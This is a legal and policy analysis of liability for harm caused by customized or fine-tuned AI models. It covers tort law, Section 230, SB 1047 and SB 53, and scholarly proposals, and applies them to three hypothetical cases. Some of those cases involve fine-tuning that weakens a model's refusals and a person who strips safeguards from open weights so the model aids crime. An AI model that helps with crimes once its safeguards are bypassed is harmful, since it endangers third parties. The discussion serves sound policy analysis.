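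Causation is harder to prove. A deliberate crime often relieves earlier, less blameworthy parties of liability, but usually not if their conduct was careless because it risked that crime. This exception suits AI safeguards well, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests so that people cannot use them for crime. The developer's best defense is that the user could have found the same help in a search engine or another model, so the missing refusal made no difference. The developer may also cite the Supreme Court's unanimous 2023 decision that Twitter's algorithmic recommendations of ISIS content did not make it liable for a terrorist attack, but that case concerned aiding terrorism, not defective product design.

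The victim can also sue for negligence, which does not require a product. She must show that the company owed her a duty, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. Negligence suits claims against customizers, who may have skipped an inexpensive test. Hacker and Holweg would have the original developer test the base model in general conditions and the customizer test the adapted version in its actual setting. In their view, the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from the customizer's use, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations.

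Under negligence, unlike strict liability, the victim bears the loss if every company was careful and the AI agent still caused harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders.

### Section 230 and the question of who wrote the output

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another" content provider. A content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A service that helps create unlawful material therefore loses its immunity for that material.

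Two rulings issued by a federal judge in Northern California on March 24, 2026, show where Section 230's protection may end. Both cases concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes both rulings at length. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the victims alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the advertisements, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge accepted that the tools needed the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta".

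In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread scammers' advertisements. The judge found that the scammers alone had created the fraudulent content and that Meta's tools were neutral, so Section 230 protected the company.

The *Bouck* victims still lost in June, when the judge dismissed their case under a 1998 federal statute that bars many state-law suits over misstatements in securities sales. They had defeated immunity by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but the same argument brought their case within that statute. The March ruling was based on allegations, and a trial court's reasoning does not bind other judges.

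In a suit over a customized model, the original developer would argue that the customizer's data and the user's prompt produced the output. The customizer would argue that the words came from the original developer's model, and so from "another" provider. Neither argument is enough, because under Section 230 content can have several creators. If both companies helped make the output unlawful, both can lose their immunity.

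The case for immunity is still serious. A model writes in response to a request, and a user who asks for something unlawful may be the only person who contributed the unlawful element. If developers could be liable for whatever people did with text from their writing tools, they would have good reason to block lawful crime fiction too. Courts have also protected automated tools. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) cites appeals court decisions that protected neutral recommendation features, and a 2024 ruling that a site kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. But another appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations to a child fell outside Section 230.

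The argument is strongest when a model only polishes or repeats what the user typed. It is weak when the user asks how to do something and the model supplies a method he did not know, because it is then hard to attribute the harmful information to anyone but the companies that built the tool.

### Who would have to pay in the three cases

In Case A, the woman could claim under the EU directive only if the threats caused her medically recognized psychological harm. She would also have to show that the fiction service was defective, which is difficult because anyone can write a threat without AI. If she succeeded, the business would be liable as the manufacturer. The original developer would say that any defect came from the business's design, although the developer had allowed the business to relax the default. In the United States, both companies could argue that the user chose the target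 and sent the threats himself, so Section 230 gives them a better defense here than in Case B. The user is the only person she can sue with much confidence.

Case B is the strongest of the three for the victim. Under the directive, the business is liable even though it meant no harm, provided that the weaker refusals made its product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The original developer authorized and ran the fine-tuning, so it cannot easily argue that the defect arose outside its control. It could still blame the business's instructions, but the business supplied ordinary records and never asked for weaker safeguards. A US victim could accuse the business of failing to test the model and the developer of failing to warn about a known effect of fine-tuning. Section 230 would probably not protect either company if the model supplied the dangerous help. Both could still argue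 that the user would have found the same help elsewhere.

In Case C, the most obvious defendant is the person who removed the safeguards, but the directive does not apply to a hobbyist who shares free software outside any commercial activity. If the original developer released the model commercially, the victim could sue the developer, which would reply that the defect arose after release and outside its control. The victim could respond that the license authorized the change, or that the safeguards were too easy to remove from the start. A US court would face much the same dispute and would also have to decide whether the crime broke the causal chain. The site that hosted the altered model would have a stronger Section 230 defense than the developer, since someone else supplied the file. If the criminal has no money, the victim may recover nothing. The directive allows member states to set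 up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to.

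## Proposals for dividing responsibility: California's SB 1047 and legal scholars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have kept the original developer responsible for most altered copies of its model. It passed in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill is still worth studying because it set a numerical threshold at which a customizer would take on a developer's duties.

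### When a customizer became a developer

The bill applied to *covered models*, defined until 2027 as models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A customizer who fine-tuned such a model became a developer only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

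Below those limits, the altered version was generally a *covered model derivative*. The term also covered unmodified copies, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives would cause a *critical harm*, and it could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. It also had to write a safety plan explaining how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

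Critical harms were disasters, such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The threats in Case A and the single injury in Case B fall far below that level, so ordinary tort law would still have governed both.

The state's attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sought damages as well as penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Developers could not have used contracts to shift this liability to customers in exchange for access, so the indemnities that OpenAI and Anthropic require would not have covered it.

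### What "materially enabled" meant

Under SB 1047, a developer was responsible only for harm that its model "caused or materially enabled", a phrase the California Legislature left undefined. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, predicts that judges would ask whether a criminal could have done the same harm without the developer's model. Calvin writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that if a bad actor makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch, the original developer did not enable the harm. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

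The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was narrow. In Calvin's example, it would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a bioweapon, even though every paper was public. Another exclusion covered models combined with other software, if the model did not materially add to the software's ability to cause harm.

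If liability depends on what the criminal could have done otherwise, two companies that published equally capable open-weight models could each argue that he would have used the other's. California courts can avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and they might have read "materially enabled" in the same way.

### An expensive fine-tune and a cheap one

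Suppose a developer trains a model using 3×10^26 operations, and a customizer then spends $20 million on fine-tuning that takes 5×10^25. Under SB 1047, the customizer would have become a developer and would have had to write its own safety plan, undergo outside audits every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the EU's one-third test, the threshold for this model is 10^26 operations. The customizer used half of that, so it would normally not become a provider.

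The results differ because California's threshold was a fixed number, while the EU's rises with the amount of computation used to train the original model. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the two thresholds are almost the same. For one trained with 10^27, the EU threshold is about eleven times California's.

In Case C, the person who removes the safeguards spends far too little to count as a developer. Suppose someone then uses the republished model to attack a power grid and causes $600 million in damage. The original developer would have been answerable if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had materially enabled the attack. It could have defended itself by showing, for example, that it had tested the model with the safeguards removed and found that the model gave little help with such attacks.

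A drafting flaw complicates this result. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives covered only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a model fine-tuned for less was not a derivative under the bill's literal wording. This was probably a mistake, since the *Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. The flaw might not have helped the developer anyway, because the bill also counted harm that the original model itself materially enabled.

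### The open-weight objection and the August amendments

Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not control what other people did with copies. The bill's defenders replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies under their own control. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care, so the bill mainly clarified an existing duty.

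The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, amended it in August 2024, partly to meet these concerns. Calvin explains that the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning became permanent and that only a customizer's own fine-tuning counted toward it. This protected people who built on open models with an unknown history. Another amendment replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care.

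These changes helped customizers more than the companies that publish weights. A company can't control copies of the weights after release, but it decides whether to release them, and the bill would have held it accountable for that decision. If anyone can remove the safeguards cheaply, a careful developer has to consider what the model could do without them. If it could help cause mass casualties, reasonable care might mean keeping the weights private. The open-weight developers were therefore right that the bill could have prevented some releases. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on how dangerous those models would have been.

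### The veto and SB 53

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention derivatives or open weights.

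Research on customization partly supports his point about size. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which most techniques for improving finished models raised benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A customizer could therefore make a smaller model much more capable without coming near the bill's thresholds.

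Newsom's stated objection, that SB 1047 was too narrow, would have been a reason to widen the bill. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that this was Newsom's real reason, because a broader bill would have been even more likely to be vetoed. CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047* reports that observers also attributed the veto to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from California members of Congress.

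In September 2025, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the duty of reasonable care against critical harm, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the derivatives rule. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety plan, but SB 53 does not make the developer responsible for what other people do with altered copies of its model.

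### Whether to regulate customizers, original developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which a government could combine. The first is to regulate customizers directly, for example by making them register, test their modified models and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. However, customizers are numerous and often small. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from about 1,000 customer organizations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Many customizers could not afford expert testing, and those who modify models to commit crimes would probably ignore the rules.

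A government could instead require original developers to guard against what customizers might do. Developers could vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, limit the amount of fine-tuning, or leave a margin of safety for later improvements to the model. Many already do some of this, but most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public. For models behind an API, they could lead to intrusive monitoring or bans on harmless changes, because a developer that is responsible for every modification has good reason to permit few of them.

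The third policy adds no new duties and relies on tort law and voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it imposes costs only when somebody suffers harm. But it develops slowly, and victims have trouble proving what happened inside a model.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, and they recommend that any government regulating original developers require them to consider likely modifications. They would add duties for a small group of customizers if modified models still caused enough harm. These duties would apply if the original model was already regulated and the customizer either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk. The customizer would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

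This plan would cover the person who removed the safeguards in Case C, if anyone could identify them. It would probably not cover the business in Case B, which did not know that its training had weakened the model's refusals. Because the duties depend on what the customizer knows or has reason to believe, a business that never tests its model may avoid them. If original developers had to warn customers about this effect of fine-tuning, it would be harder for a business to claim that it did not know.

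### Comparing the original and the modified model

Hacker and Holweg would make a customizer a model provider under the AI Act if either its modification exceeded the one-third threshold or a "consequence scan" revealed a major new risk. A consequence scan is a structured review of who could suffer harm and how. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might not. A system prompt instructing the model to produce hate speech would fail.

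They were responding to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which treated models as general-purpose above 10^22 operations. The final text raised that figure to 10^23 and added the fallback thresholds, but kept one third as the main test and did not add a consequence scan, so their central criticism still applies.

The scan can miss harmful changes to the model. Hacker and Holweg say that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, but they warn that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behavior unexpectedly. In Case B, a scan of ordinary business records would probably find nothing, and only a test of the finished model would reveal the damage.

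To assign liability, they would compare the modified model with the original using repeated tests rather than a single request. Suppose each version receives a harmful request 1,000 times. If the original complies twice and the modified version 300 times, the modification caused the problem and the customizer alone should be liable. If the original complies 300 times and the modified version does no worse, the original developer is responsible. If the original complies 150 times and the modified version 300 times, the developer and the customizer both contributed and may be jointly and severally liable.

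The comparison requires a reliable copy of the original, so Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository. If a developer did not deposit its model there, a new law could presume that the original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. The developer could do this through a neutral third party, without publishing the model.

However, the tests measure how the original model behaves before anyone changes it, not how easily its safeguards fail afterward. In Case C, the original would refuse and the altered copy would comply, so the original developer would escape liability even if it had known that anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon. A fairer comparison would also have an expert apply a standard, inexpensive fine-tune to the original and measure how many of its refusals remain.

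### Dividing responsibility by intent

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides responsibility according to the human decisions behind an output. He describes five layers:

- choosing the goal that training rewards
- selecting the data and training the model
- deploying it, including the system prompt and safeguards
- writing the request
- watching for harm afterward and responding to it

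At each layer, a court would ask whether the decision belonged to this party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear. The more specifically someone intended the output, the greater their responsibility. Hilbert compares a model to a die. A manufacturer of fair dice chooses the range of possible results, though not any particular roll, and should answer for dangers it could foresee in that range.

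In Case A, the user intended the threats and would bear the largest share of responsibility. The business chose to relax the default and the original developer chose to allow it, so each might bear a smaller share. Case B is harder because nobody intended to weaken the model's refusals. A court would have to decide what each company should have foreseen, as it already does under negligence law, so considering intent helps least in the cases where the companies' shares are most uncertain.

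Hilbert acknowledges that existing law has no settled way to calculate each company's share of liability when several build one system. As one possible model, he cites the US law on cleaning up toxic waste, which he describes as making each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. He also suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility from the developer of an open model to those who deploy and use it. That may be fair between those parties, but warning a user does not protect or compensate a stranger whom the user injures.

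### Placing the burden on one party

Strict liability for original developers would spare courts much of the work of dividing fault. A victim would only have to show that the model contributed to her injury. The developer could spread the cost across its customers and would have a reason to improve its safeguards even where no one could prove in court that the existing ones were unreasonable. Hacker and Holweg make a similar economic argument for regulating developers, who can often fix a problem at the lowest cost.

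Strict liability could expose companies to large losses. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn that imposing it on those who deploy AI agents would discourage the use of agents unless companies had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. The problem would be even harder for original developers, who would pay for uses they never see. A developer that gives its model weights away cannot charge users to cover the risk. Customizers would also have less reason to test their products unless the developer could recover its losses from careless customizers. Allowing that recovery would still require courts to divide fault.

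A compensation fund could limit that exposure. Hilbert points to the US vaccine injury compensation program, which is funded by a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay victims in Case C, although someone would still have to decide which companies pay into it and how much.

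The opposite approach is to hold the misuser responsible. The misuser chose the victim and intended the harm, and punishing him does not restrict the many people who use the same model lawfully. The argument is strongest when he worked hard to defeat good safeguards. Hilbert would shift responsibility toward a user whose instructions dominated the harmful output or who got around reasonable protections, but would keep the company liable if those protections were inadequate. If the misuser alone were liable, many victims would get no compensation, and companies would have less reason to take even cheap precautions.

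### US bills on customizers and developers

Several US bills would make a customizer liable as a developer. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a product, and the bill's text counts fine-tuning as part of a product's design. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that strict liability under the bill would not cover harm caused by a substantial modification, which would help the original developer in Case C. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. Illinois's proposed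 *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* would likewise treat a deployer as a developer after a "material and substantial change". Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties also want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. Other proposals would protect developers. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's narrower RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers that publish certain technical information from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems. It would therefore not help the developers in Cases A, B or C. The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January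 2027 unless it passes them first.
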